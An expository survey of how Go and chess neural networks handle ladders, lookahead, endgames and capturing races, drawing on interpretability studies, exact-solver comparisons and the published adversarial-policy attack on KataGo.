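### Newer networks

Ladder tests lag behind the programs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Ti-Rong Wu, 2025) still cites ELF OpenGo as the example of a strong program that mishandles ladders. In September 2026, KataGo's training site reported that its transformer networks were training well and were probably not yet as strong as they should be, but overall strength is weak evidence of how well a network handles ladders. Ju and colleagues' results give some reason to expect transformer layers to help. However, their networks were small and learned from human games, so the 80% score is not an estimate for KataGo's current networks, which learn from self-play with search.

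## Evidence from inside the networks on whether they look ahead

Leela Zero's 40-block network distinguished xela's working ladder from the broken one without search, but the test doesn't show how. Because the network learned from the results of tree search, it might follow the ladder internally or use a shortcut. Researchers can investigate this by changing values inside a network during a run and checking how its move changes.

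### Copying values from one run into another

The main method is activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute from a position. Suppose Black has just run to E4 in the D4 ladder and White is considering F4. A researcher runs the network on two boards, one with a black ladder breaker at Q16 and one without. The network assigns F4 a low probability with the breaker and a high one without it. The researcher then repeats the run without the breaker, but replaces the activations at one place in the network with those saved from the run with the breaker. The later layers compute as usual from the altered values.

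If F4 then becomes as unlikely as it was with the breaker on the board, the copied values carried the information about the breaker. If nothing changes, they made no difference to this choice. For results in between, researchers can measure the effect as

(log *p*<sub>patched</sub> − log *p*<sub>none</sub>) / (log *p*<sub>breaker</sub> − log *p*<sub>none</sub>),

where each *p* is the probability of F4. Unlike a probe, this tests whether the network uses the information it holds. However, patching can detect only what differs between the two boards. Both boards contain the start of a ladder, so this comparison can't show how the network recognises one.

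### One channel for the ladder breaker

Haoxing Du used this method on a 40-block Leela Zero network in the 2023 study *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. The network's input does not include ladder results computed by ordinary code.

Du generated pairs of artificial boards on which Black was chasing a white group and had the next move. One board in each pair had a ladder breaker and the other did not. Over 50 pairs, the move that continued the ladder had an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. (These are averages of the logarithms, converted back to probabilities.)

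After each residual block, the network holds 256 numbers for every point on the board. A channel is the 19 × 19 grid of values that one of these numbers takes across the board. Du found that channel 118 alone carried most of the information about the breaker. Copying its values in the first five blocks replaced 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks produce. This produced 79.9% of the full effect, enough to lower the average probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower the probability only to about 27%.

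The judgement also formed about as early as it could. On Du's example board, information about the breaker needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, and by the fifth block channel 118 looked very different with and without the breaker. The first ten blocks had almost no direct effect on the output, so later blocks must use this early result to adjust the move probabilities.

Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics, despite having hoped to find signs of internal search. A few channels seemed to play the ladder out, but patching showed that they did not influence the move.

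### Shortcut or step-by-step scan

When Du moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the move probabilities changed completely but channel 118 barely changed, so the channel doesn't detect ladders. The network apparently detects stones in the right direction whether or not there is a ladder, and detects the ladder separately. This resembles checking a few diagonals for a ladder breaker, which takes far fewer steps than playing out the moves.

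The timing is strong evidence that the network does not play the ladder out move by move. A ladder takes about 30 moves to reach a breaker seven or eight points away, but the network has only 11 convolutional layers up to the end of the fifth block, too few to simulate one move per layer. It could still have scanned the diagonal one step per layer. Du traced the formation of channel 118 through 154 combinations of block and channel, but these accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect, so most of the mechanism is unknown.

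The study covered simple ladders on artificial boards, in one network without search. Du used only two starting lengths because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders, so the results explain some of the network's successes better than its failures. The detailed analysis covered only one of the four ladder directions, although Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman found similar early channels for the others.

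Comparing boards with and without a breaker also can't show how precise the shortcut is. Moving the breaker one point at a time, as Uberdude suggested, would test that.

### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reached a different conclusion about a chess network. They examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program. This network also learned from the results of tree search, but it is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch one square at a time.

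In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third in the sequence, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They intended this to isolate computations more sophisticated than recognising obvious patterns.

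At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

This information travels partly through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often passed it from the third move's destination to the first move's, and cutting that single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads link squares according to how a particular type of piece moves. Stopping the relevant ones from passing on information from the third move's square had an effect of at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, which suggests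 that the network uses the consequences of the third move.

A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The first probe's accuracy therefore depends heavily on what the network learned in training.

The results apply to a narrow selection of positions. Only 2.5% of the original puzzles passed the filters, which favoured cases where lookahead was useful and successful. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The study also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so it did not test whether the network compares several lines.

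### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still better than on an untrained network. Cruz considers this close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

The effects were large when the opponent captured a piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, but much smaller when the player's next move was to the square the opponent had just moved to. The head in layer 12 responded to the same patterns whether they occurred early or late in the line, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances.

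Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network rated two lines about equally. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is evidence that the network compares alternatives, although a tree search compares far more than two short lines.

All of this could also come from recognising patterns that span several moves. A network might learn that a certain arrangement of knight, pawn, rook and king, including h4, is winning. Patching h4 would then disrupt the pattern even if the network never worked out the moves in order. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Because the network reuses one head at different distances, it is less likely to have memorised whole lines, but a general rule for short patterns would also fit the results.

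### Right answers that the last layers discard

A network can also find the right move in an intermediate layer and then choose another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each layer of Leela Chess Zero directly into its output layers to see which move it would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

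The network still showed signs of lookahead in puzzles it failed to solve. The third move's square had an unusually large effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. About 87% of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it chose the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

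Search is well suited to correcting such errors because it can compare the positions that follow different moves. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move the network chose. When the researchers ran the search used to generate training data, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the visits.

A Go network may likewise judge a position correctly in its earlier blocks and still choose the wrong move. Du found that some late blocks in Leela Zero lowered the probability of the ladder move when there was no breaker, which is weak evidence of a similar effect. It isn't clear whether this ever makes the network choose another move when the ladder works.

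The newer chess network BT4 can miss even an immediate checkmate. In one example from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), it gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that mates at once and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Removing one of White's own pawns, which had no bearing on the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. The team traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. They also reproduced the earlier lookahead result in one position and found that the network computes rival moves largely in parallel, using mostly different internal features for each.

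### Accuracy by length of mate

Forced checkmates test how well a chess network handles longer lines. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested BT4 without search on puzzles in which the player can force mate in one to five of their own moves. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network's top choice preserved the forced mate at every turn.

Results decline with length partly because longer mates require more correct choices. To remove this effect, the last column below shows each result divided by the one for the next shorter mate. This gives a rough estimate of how often the network gets the first move right, assuming the rest of the line is as hard as a typical puzzle of its length.

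| Mate in | Moves by both players | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75% |

The first move becomes harder to find as the mate gets longer, which fits Cruz's finding that information about later moves is weaker. The exact figures depend on the choice of puzzles and scoring; Lin and colleagues measured 70.7% for mate in five with the same network. Chess mates also branch more than ladders, so we can't use the table to predict accuracy on a 40-move ladder.

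Across a broader set of puzzles, BT4 ranked the correct move second in 71% of the cases it got wrong, so a search would normally try that move early. Fine-tuning through self-play raised accuracy on mate in four from 77% to 81%. Another version, fine-tuned only on puzzles, solved more puzzles but was about 260 Elo weaker overall.

### A convolutional network that plans

Convolutional networks can learn to plan too. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some of its channels mark the direction in which a box will later move from each square. The network extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few steps, which lets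 another path replace it.

Erasing the stored values in 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 points, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels erased.

This is close to what a network would need in order to follow a ladder along its diagonal. However, the Sokoban network is recurrent. It applies three layers three times before each move and keeps its plan in memory between moves, while Leela Zero runs each of its blocks once and starts again at the next turn. Even the recurrent network had trouble with long paths. It had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and to get it to solve a 40 × 40 level, the researchers multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend its plans.

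### Reconciling the Go and chess results

The results most likely differ because the positions call for different computations. A ladder repeats one pattern, which makes a shortcut possible. A knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate has no such repetition, and each move changes what the other pieces can do. The same network could learn a shortcut for ladders and some lookahead for short tactical fights. Du did not test such fights, so the Leela Zero study doesn't show that the network lacks lookahead in general.

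The choice of positions sharpened this contrast. Du used simple ladders, for which a shortcut works well, while Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that a weaker network could solve.

The networks also differ in the depth at which these computations occur. Leela Zero formed its ladder judgement in the first five of 40 blocks, whereas the third move's square in the chess network mattered most around layer 10 of 15. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) found a related pattern in Maia-3, a chess network that takes a player's rating as input. At higher ratings, deeper attention heads contributed more, especially for specific tactics such as knight forks. This fits the idea that tactical calculation needs more stages than checking for a ladder breaker.

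Architecture probably also matters, since attention can pass information from a future move's square to the current move's square in one layer. But the Sokoban results show that convolution alone does not prevent planning. To separate the effect of architecture from that of position type, researchers could run Jenner and colleagues' test on Leela Zero with short capturing problems, patching activations at the points where the third and fifth moves would be played.

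### Seven moves of lookahead in a 40-move ladder

Looking seven moves ahead, as the chess network may do in some positions, would not be enough for a Go network to read a long ladder. In the D4 ladder, the seventh move is Black's run to F6, which is still ten columns and ten rows from the breaker at Q16. A network that judges such a ladder correctly at the start must therefore use some other method, such as Du's shortcut.

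Learned lookahead could still reduce the search needed. Suppose the network can correctly predict the result of a 40-move ladder seven moves before the end, so the search only has to reach move 33. If each forced move keeps 80% of the visits, a search of 1,600 visits reaches move 33 about once on average, and move 40 about 0.2 times. If each move keeps 90%, the averages are about 49 and 24.

A reliable shortcut would save much more, because it could give the right answer before the search begins. But if the ladder changes direction or a stone stands just off its path, the shortcut may give a wrong answer just as confidently, and the search then has to follow the line far enough to correct it.

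## Comparison with positions whose best play is known

A match between two programs can hide mistakes that neither of them punishes. In the slides *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), Martin Müller notes that when a program plays itself, Black wins some games and White wins others. With perfect play, every game from the same starting position would have the same result, so the program must be making mistakes, but the results don't show where.

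Exact answers can reveal such errors. Two leading programs for the board game awari were thought to play almost perfectly until other researchers solved the game and found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. More recently, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp, and found that the programs were strong but did not routinely play perfectly.

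### KataGo against an exact endgame solver

Go has no complete tables of best play like those for chess endgames with up to seven pieces, because a Go board fills up during play, while captures simplify a chess game. Husna's master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Analyzing KataGo* (2024), used endgames that a program can solve by dividing them into parts. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) is a shorter account of the same work.

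The solver first identifies stones that the opponent can't capture and the territory they enclose. The remaining points form separate areas. In each area, the solver searches all local sequences, including those in which one player moves twice in a row because the other has played elsewhere. It then compares how much a player gains from each move. If no move is clearly best, a minimax search chooses among the leading candidates. This method can solve endgames that last more than 60 moves.

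Husna started with 22 problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play. A second set contains the same problems with safe stones added to separate the areas. The solver played out nine of these modified problems, which produced 126 more positions. Another 371 came from simplified versions of problem C.11, whose full 19 × 19 board has 29 separate areas.

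KataGo then chose a move in each position, using either a weak network with 6 blocks or a strong one with 18. The table shows how often the move was optimal, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
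| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from simplified C.11 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while most of the original problems have only one or two. Search also removed a larger share of the errors in easier positions. With the strong network, 100 visits removed about 69% of the errors in the perfect-game positions but only 37% in the original problems.

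The weak network played the wrong move in a position with only three unsettled points. The strong network made mistakes only in larger endgames, where it often played a capture instead of a slightly more valuable move elsewhere.

These endgames can be as long as a ladder, but the players can switch between areas at every turn, so there are many possible orders of play. They test whether a program can distinguish moves whose values differ by a point or less.

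### A thousand times more visits

Husna and Müller next doubled the visit limit ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

In modified problem C.11, the strong network found a winning move, P9, after about 1,600 visits. With more visits, the estimated value of P9 fell and the search switched to C5, which loses. The program gave similar values to winning and losing moves, so its earlier correct choice may have been partly luck. More visits help only if they reach positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

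In original problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. The network gave it a prior of 10%, while three losing moves had priors of 35%, 17% and 11%. The search never chose K1, even with 200,000 visits. Its estimate of White's winning chances stayed between about 30% and 34%, although White wins with correct play. A prior of 10% is high enough for the search to try a move early, so it probably failed mainly because it misjudged the positions that followed.

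KataGo also played matches from these positions against the solver. Playing the winning side, KataGo won 109 of 120 games that started from perfect-game positions. The solver won all 120 when it had the winning side. The thesis gives KataGo's limit in these matches as 100 visits per move, while the later paper gives 500. At the 1.7% error rate in the table, about six moves per game would be enough to lose 11 games in 120, so a program can choose the right move nearly every time and still lose a noticeable share of games from winning positions.

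In an earlier study, *On the Road to Perfection?*, the same group (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used endgame tables to test Leela Chess Zero's network with and without search in endgames with three or four pieces. Search corrected most errors but not all. According to Müller's slides, the network alone sometimes blundered when the result was only a few moves away, while even a small search eliminated all errors at a "decision depth" (a measure based mainly on the distance to checkmate) below 35. Some errors took more search to correct, and in one position the search needed about 12,000 simulations to switch from a drawing king move to a winning one.

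### What a proof requires

A proof that a player can win has to include an answer to every legal defence. Researchers represent it as a solution tree, which needs only one winning move at each of that player's turns but has to include every legal move at each of the opponent's turns.

In the D4 ladder with no breaker, Black has 29 turns, with about 330 empty points to choose from at each. A complete proof that the ladder captures Black therefore has to cover about 9,500 black moves along the main line, nearly all of which lose to the same immediate capture.

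Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) would visit only a small fraction of these moves, because most have very low priors. Its estimate of White's winning chances could be just as high even if one of the unvisited moves saved Black. A program can't use the convergence theorems for MCTS to determine when it has searched enough to rule this out.

A tree search can also produce proofs if it tracks exact results. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (2020) describes an existing method that marks parts of the tree as solved. A position is a proven win once one of the player's moves leads to a proven win, and a proven loss once all of them lead to proven losses. The method takes a lot of memory and may revisit the same positions many times.

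### Relevance zones

Most defences in a local fight fail for the same reason, so a solver can save time by ruling them out together. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this with relevance zones. A relevance zone is a set of points for which, if the stones inside it stay the same, the same player wins regardless of what is on the rest of the board.

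The solver finds these zones as it searches. In one of their examples, White is trying to make two eyes on a 7 × 7 board and Black moves first:

1. Black tries D1. White answers at E2 and makes two eyes. The white group and its eyes form the first zone.
2. D1 lies outside this zone, so it did nothing to stop White. Every other black move outside the zone fails to the same answer.
3. The zone contains three empty points, E2, F2 and G1. The rules forbid Black from playing at G1, which leaves E2 and F2.
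4. White has a winning answer to each of these. Together, the zones of the three answers form the relevance zone of the starting position.

The solver proves the win by trying three black moves instead of every legal one. As it works back towards the start of a longer line, it adds each winning move to the zone. It must also enlarge the zone when captures depend on stones just outside it. Earlier solvers either relied on a person to mark the relevant area or tested what would happen if the defender passed.

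Shih and colleagues tested the method on 106 life-and-death problems from a book by the professional Cho Chikun, leaving out problems whose solution depends on seki or ko. In each problem, one player has to make a group permanently safe. Each solver had five minutes per problem, enough for about 150,000 simulations.

| Network | Proofs without zones | Proofs with zones |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 0 | 36 |
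| Faster to Life | 6 | 68 |

ELF OpenGo scored zero because its search didn't finish a proof for any of the problems, though it may still have played the right first move in some. An ordinary AlphaZero-type network isn't trained to favour a win in ten moves over one in a hundred, but shorter wins help a solver because they leave fewer defences to check. Shih and colleagues therefore trained the Faster to Life network to estimate the chance of making a safe group within a given number of moves. An older solver with hand-written Go knowledge solved 11 problems.

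A later version stored the patterns of stones inside proven zones and reused them when they reappeared. This raised the number of solved problems from 68 to 83. On those 83, it was 4.74 times as fast as the version that reused results only when the whole board matched.

### Where the network and the proof disagreed

In the December 2025 study, Ti-Rong Wu's team examined seven of the 83 solved problems. The clearest disagreements involved a rare tactic called *ishinoshita* ("under the stones"), in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the emptied space to capture some of the opponent's stones.

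In Problem 6, Black can live this way, but partway through the solution the network's value output was 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Problem 7, the network gave the winning first move its second-highest prior, 0.11, and the move was easy for the search to find. However, the network rated the position after that move at 0.99 for Black, almost the opposite of the −0.95 that the search eventually reached.

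Correcting such errors can take a lot of searching. The solver that matched only whole boards searched 522,342 positions to prove Problem 6 and 251,137 to prove Problem 7. With stored patterns, it searched 46,557 and 22,992. These figures cover the complete proofs, so the search may have found the right first move much earlier. Wu's team suspects that such patterns were too rare in the training data and suggests adding more.

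The network could also give a higher probability to a slower solution. At one point in Problem 5, it gave 0.24 to a move that leads to a long win and 0.13 to one that leads to a shorter win. Either move would have worked in a game, but the solver without stored patterns ran about 300,000 simulations on the first move before it proved the second.

The solvers' answers differed from the book's in two problems. In Problem 4, they found a second way to live that the book doesn't mention. In Problem 3, one solver chose a move that the book counts as a failure because it leaves Black with less territory. The solver's proof is still valid for its goal, which was only to keep some of the stones alive.

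These examples don't give an error rate, because an amateur 6-dan player selected them for their interesting features. The network was also small, with five residual blocks, so a larger one might make fewer such errors.

### Language models that reason in writing

In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 600 life-and-death problems. On hard problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a correct first move 33% of the time when given four options and 19% when it had to find the move itself. KataGo, with 200 visits, scored 58% and 43%. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the scores don't describe the newest ones. Bai and colleagues found that models often answered wrongly because they never considered the right first move, accepted a line without checking the opponent's best reply, or abandoned a promising line too early. Without options to choose from,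 models also spread their effort over many plausible moves. Other failures came from losing track of coordinates, liberties or captures, so organising the search better would not fix everything.

Bai and colleagues used another language model to convert the written reasoning into trees, but these are only loosely comparable to MCTS trees. An MCTS visit usually adds one position to the tree, whereas a sentence might cover several moves or repeat an earlier idea. The written reasoning also might not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and some companies provide only summaries of it. Accuracy is easier to compare, but it depends only on the first move, which a model can get right without reading the rest of the line. The comparison may also be unfair to KataGo, which evaluates the whole board and may choose a more valuable move elsewhere when it isn't limited to four options.

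### Ladders that cross the board

The positions in these tests are small or enclosed, so they provide little evidence about long ladders. Husna's solver depends on safe stones to separate areas of the board, but the stones in a ladder aren't safe, and the fight runs through areas that would otherwise be separate. Bai and colleagues kept only problems whose relevant stones lie in a limited part of the board.

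A relevance zone must include every point where a single extra stone would change the result, though it can include other points too. For the D4 ladder, the required points include all those where a black stone would break the ladder, from the lower left to the upper right. The closest example in the December 2025 study is Problem 1, in which Black kept putting white stones in atari and the zone stretched well beyond the original stones. Black could have kept the zone smaller by capturing them sooner.

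Zones can be large even on small boards. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,000 positions from a version of Go on a 7 × 7 board in which White only has to make one safe group. The zones covered 26.5 of the 49 points on average. Solving each position repeatedly while forbidding the solver to rely on certain points reduced the average to 22.8. In one position, White's answers to different black moves were in different parts of the board, so the combined zone initially covered the whole board. The solver shrank the zone by choosing answers closer together.

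Even with a proof that White can capture the D4 stone, Black wouldn't know where to play. Black might place a ladder breaker near the upper right corner that also threatens something there. White then has to choose between capturing the stone and answering the threat. The right choice depends on the value of the whole position, which no solver can calculate exactly in the middle of a 19 × 19 game.

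## Capturing races and large encircled groups

Programs misjudged capturing races long before they used deep networks. A person can tell who wins a simple race by comparing liberties, but a random playout fills them in no particular order, so a race that one side has already won can look almost even. Value networks don't have this problem, but they can rate a very large group as safe when it is about to die. In 2022, researchers trained a weak program to beat KataGo by exploiting that error.

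### Races in random playouts

In a simple race with no shared liberties, if Black is to move and has six liberties against White's seven, Black loses by one move. Suppose instead that a playout fills the 13 liberties in random order, regardless of which player plays at each point, and the first group with none left dies. The last point to fill is then always a liberty of the surviving group. Seven of the 13 points are White's liberties, so White survives in 7/13 of the playouts, or 54%. With more playouts, the estimate converges to 54%, even though White always wins with correct play.

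With *a* liberties against *b*, a group survives in *a*/(*a* + *b*) of these playouts. At ten against three, that is 77%, which clearly favours the right side. The model is crude, because many programs gave their playouts simple rules, such as capturing a group in atari, which help at the end of a race but not with the moves leading up to it. The search tree can correct the error by following the race to the capture, 12 moves later, but until it gets there the playout averages do little to direct it along that line.

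Playouts handle a seki, or standoff, even worse. Both players should leave the shared liberties empty, but a typical playout continues until only eyes are left to fill. One player then has to play in the shared area and loses their group, so playouts almost never reach the correct result.

### Two fights at once

*Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013) tested programs on positions of this kind. In a 2012 message to a mailing list for Go programmers, Aja Huang described the test set as 20 seki positions and 15 positions with two safe groups, all on a 9 × 9 board. Programs had to choose a move in the seki positions and were tested on their numerical evaluation of the two-group positions. Fuego, Pachi, Many Faces of Go and GnuGo all failed in many cases. One of the two-group positions later turned out to be flawed, because Black can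 kill one of the groups. The set contains no plain capturing races, so it tests the same weakness of playouts only indirectly.

In slides for a talk, Müller (2015) summarised the finding that most programs could resolve one life-and-death fight but not two at the same time. Part of the reason is that the groups' chances of survival multiply. Suppose White has two safe groups and wins if both live. If each survives in 70% of playouts, independently of the other, both survive in only 49%. The program would judge either fight correctly on its own but rate the two together as about even.

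The search tree has a similar problem. If two fights each take five exchanges of a move and a forced reply, there are 252 ways to interleave the ten exchanges, and the search may have to read the same fight again in many of them.

A prototype of Fuego lost two games to professionals in Barcelona in 2010 by misjudging the safety of groups. White had two safe groups after about ten moves, but the program kept rating them as vulnerable long afterwards. In 2012, professionals beat Zen, another search program, 6–0 on the 9 × 9 board. Müller attributes this to the professionals' deeper reading of critical lines.

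### Counting the liberties of a large group

A value network evaluates a capturing race directly from the position, so it needs at least a rough count of the liberties. This is easy for a small group, where all the relevant points are within a few layers' reach. In a long, winding group, two stones may be close together on the board but 60 steps apart along the chain that connects them. A 41-layer network that passes a running count along the chain at one stone per layer can't carry it from one to the other. The network also has to count each liberty only once, even when the empty point touches several stones of the group.

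David Wu observed that networks count liberties well on small groups but poorly on large, sprawling ones. When he supplied the counts as inputs, the blind spots for groups short of liberties disappeared, as far as he could tell. Ladder reading hardly improved. The groups in a ladder are usually small, and networks can already count their one or two liberties, but they have difficulty relating those liberties to a stone far away on the diagonal.

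*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes several fixes for known weaknesses, including KataGo's use of ordinary code to count liberties. However, KataGo's input planes mark only groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network has to work out for itself whether a large group with six has already lost its capturing race.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

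Wang and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They first blocked the passing trick that an earlier adversary had used against the raw network. The new adversary began with random weights and played repeatedly against fixed KataGo networks. It learned only from positions where it was its turn, so that it would not imitate KataGo.

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its tree search chose the adversary's moves with PUCT and sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. It could therefore find moves that lose to a correct reply but win against the reply KataGo is likely to play.

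An adversary that plays at random would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the researchers first trained theirs against an early KataGo network without search. As the adversary improved, they switched to later networks and then allowed those networks more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network that the adversary attacked.

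The adversary starts with a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up in a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. The adversary's stones occupy the space inside, so the ring doesn't have two eyes and has to escape or capture something to live. KataGo rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture it.

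In one game, KataGo with 1,600 visits estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began building the inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even a player with a few months' experience might have found.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
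| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helps KataGo, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance because each covers only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits, and giving it more did not help.

The adversary is weak against anyone else. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on KGS. On the project website's *Human games* page, the team reports that one of its members, a Go novice, beat it convincingly.

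### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player at its level would normally win no games, and its search still assumed that the opponent would reply like KataGo. In comments on the 2023 forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged ring positions that he tested by hand. He expects an adversary trained against one of these programs to beat it consistently.

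People can use the plan too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, defeated KataGo. Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's games and played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, and won even after giving it nine handicap stones. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai with the same plan, so the weakness does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one program's weights.

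### Counting round a ring

In the same comments, Wu suggests how a convolutional network might misjudge a ring. Each layer exchanges information only between neighbouring points, so a natural way to count liberties is to pass running totals along the group. For example, a stone that receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own passes four to the west.

This works if the group is shaped like a line or a tree, because there is only one route from each liberty to any given stone. In a ring, a total can travel all the way around and be counted again. Suppose 24 stones form the outline of a 7 × 7 square and have six liberties. The 40-block KataGo network has about 81 convolutional layers, enough for a total to circle the ring three times in each direction, so the network could count the six liberties as 18 or more. To prevent this, the network would have to track which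 stones a total had already passed, which is harder to learn.

The network has no trouble with small rings, such as the stones around an eye, because they are common and a few layers can span them. Wu estimates that large, weak rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a counting method that fails on them barely increases the network's training loss. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right.

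Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement went away when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared activations in pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones and had the same liberties and best moves, but only one position in each pair contained a complete ring. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board. They did not change this way in a control pair where the ring was already broken. Training on ring positions altered the same channels.

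This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties repeatedly. The channels in layer 26 may also reflect an error that began earlier, since the retrained network already differed noticeably from the old one around layer 21.

### Why search comes too late

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. During search, the same network evaluates each new position in the tree. Until a line reaches the capture, nearly all of these values are wrong in the same direction, so averaging them does not correct the error.

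The capture can be only a few moves away. Wang and colleagues measured the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the ring's capture. The average was 6.4 moves in games with 1,600 visits and 8.4 in games with ten million. A long ladder takes many more moves, but each atari in it leaves only one sensible reply. The ring is not in atari until the end, so KataGo has many plausible moves and the attacking moves seem pointless.

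When moves have similar values, PUCT distributes visits roughly in proportion to the priors. Suppose the attacker needs four more moves to capture the ring, and each has a prior of 2%. Only about one visit in 6.25 million would follow all four, even if no visits were lost on KataGo's replies. By contrast, in a 58-move ladder where each forced move keeps 99% of the visits, 56% of the visits reach the end.

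The saving move has the same problem. If the ring were safe, defending it would gain nothing, while a move elsewhere might gain points. The network therefore gives the defence a low prior, and the search rates it no higher than other moves until it has found the capture. At one stage of the adversary's training, an early KataGo network was harder to beat than later ones. The researchers think this was because the early network made more defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners often do, and some of these happened to save the group.

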